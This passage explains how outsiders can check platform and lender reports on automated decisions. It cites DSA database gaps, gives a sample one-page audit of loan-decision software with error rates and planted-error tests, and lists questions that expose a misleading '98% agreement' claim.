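The DSA gives outsiders one way to check platforms' reports. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation action to a public database, and the totals should match. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding ads, but the database held only 0.17 million. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million, and the database held 0.15 million.

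A financial supervisor can compare a lender's report with its decision log in the same way. The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits, which Zornetta (2026) regards as one of the law's most significant responses to unverifiable disclosures.

### A one-page report

The lender's report should let a supervisor understand each figure without a meeting. The example report below covers July to September 2026, when the software made 300,000 decisions.

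| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Population | All 240,000 approvals and 60,000 refusals that the software put into effect. The log matches the number of decision messages sent |
| Selection | Internal audit drew 1,200 approvals and 1,200 refusals at random. Reviewers completed every file |
| Protocol | Reviewers decided each case from the original documents before seeing the software's answer. They disagreed with it in 68 cases, and the adjudicator confirmed 45 errors |
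| Error rate | 2.0%, or about 6,000 decisions (95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%), after weighting and correction for missed errors. Confirmed errors alone give 1.2% |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 60%, from 30 of 50 planted errors over twelve months (interval 45% to 74%) |
| Refusals | 36 confirmed errors. Corrected rate 5.0% (3.4% to 7.4%) |
| Approvals | 9 confirmed errors. Corrected rate 1.25% (0.6% to 2.5%) |
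| Causes | Missed accounts caused 11 of the 36 wrong refusals, 9 of them among self-employed applicants. Tests with changed files confirmed the fault. Transfers counted as income caused 4 of the 9 wrong approvals |
| Corrections | Staff searched the log, re-decided 2,100 refusals and offered loans to 840 people. Engineers repaired the fault in October. Reviewers then checked 300 new applicants with several accounts and did not find it again |
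| Limits | The review tests whether the software follows the lending policy, not whether the policy is fair. The correction assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors in approvals and refusals. The results don't reveal the model's reasons and don't cover the version installed in October |

The intervals for the corrected rates account for random variation in both the sample and the test of the reviewers. The lender should attach the instructions given to reviewers and the list of sampled cases so that the supervisor can check any line.

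### "98% agreement"

The same lender could have sent the supervisor a single sentence: "Human reviewers agreed with 98% of our system's decisions."

This would be true, since reviewers accepted 97.8% of the software's answers after weighting for the two strata. But the sentence leaves out that the software wrongly refused about 3,000 people and that reviewers missed 20 of the 50 planted errors.

A supervisor who receives such a sentence should ask:

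- Which decisions does the 98% cover, and did they include refusals?
- How many files did reviewers read? If they accepted 49 out of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from 89% to almost 100%.
- Who chose the files, and could anyone drop or replace one?
- Did reviewers see the system's answer before they decided?
- How many known errors did they catch when someone tested them?
- Who settled the other 2%, and how many of those decisions were wrong?
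- What is the error rate among refusals, and among the groups most likely to have unusual files?
- Does a correct refusal for a false reason count as agreement?
- What caused the errors, and how many other applicants did the lender find with the same problem?
- Is the version that reviewers checked still making the decisions?

The question about known errors is probably the best one to start with, because the 98% is hard to interpret without the answer.
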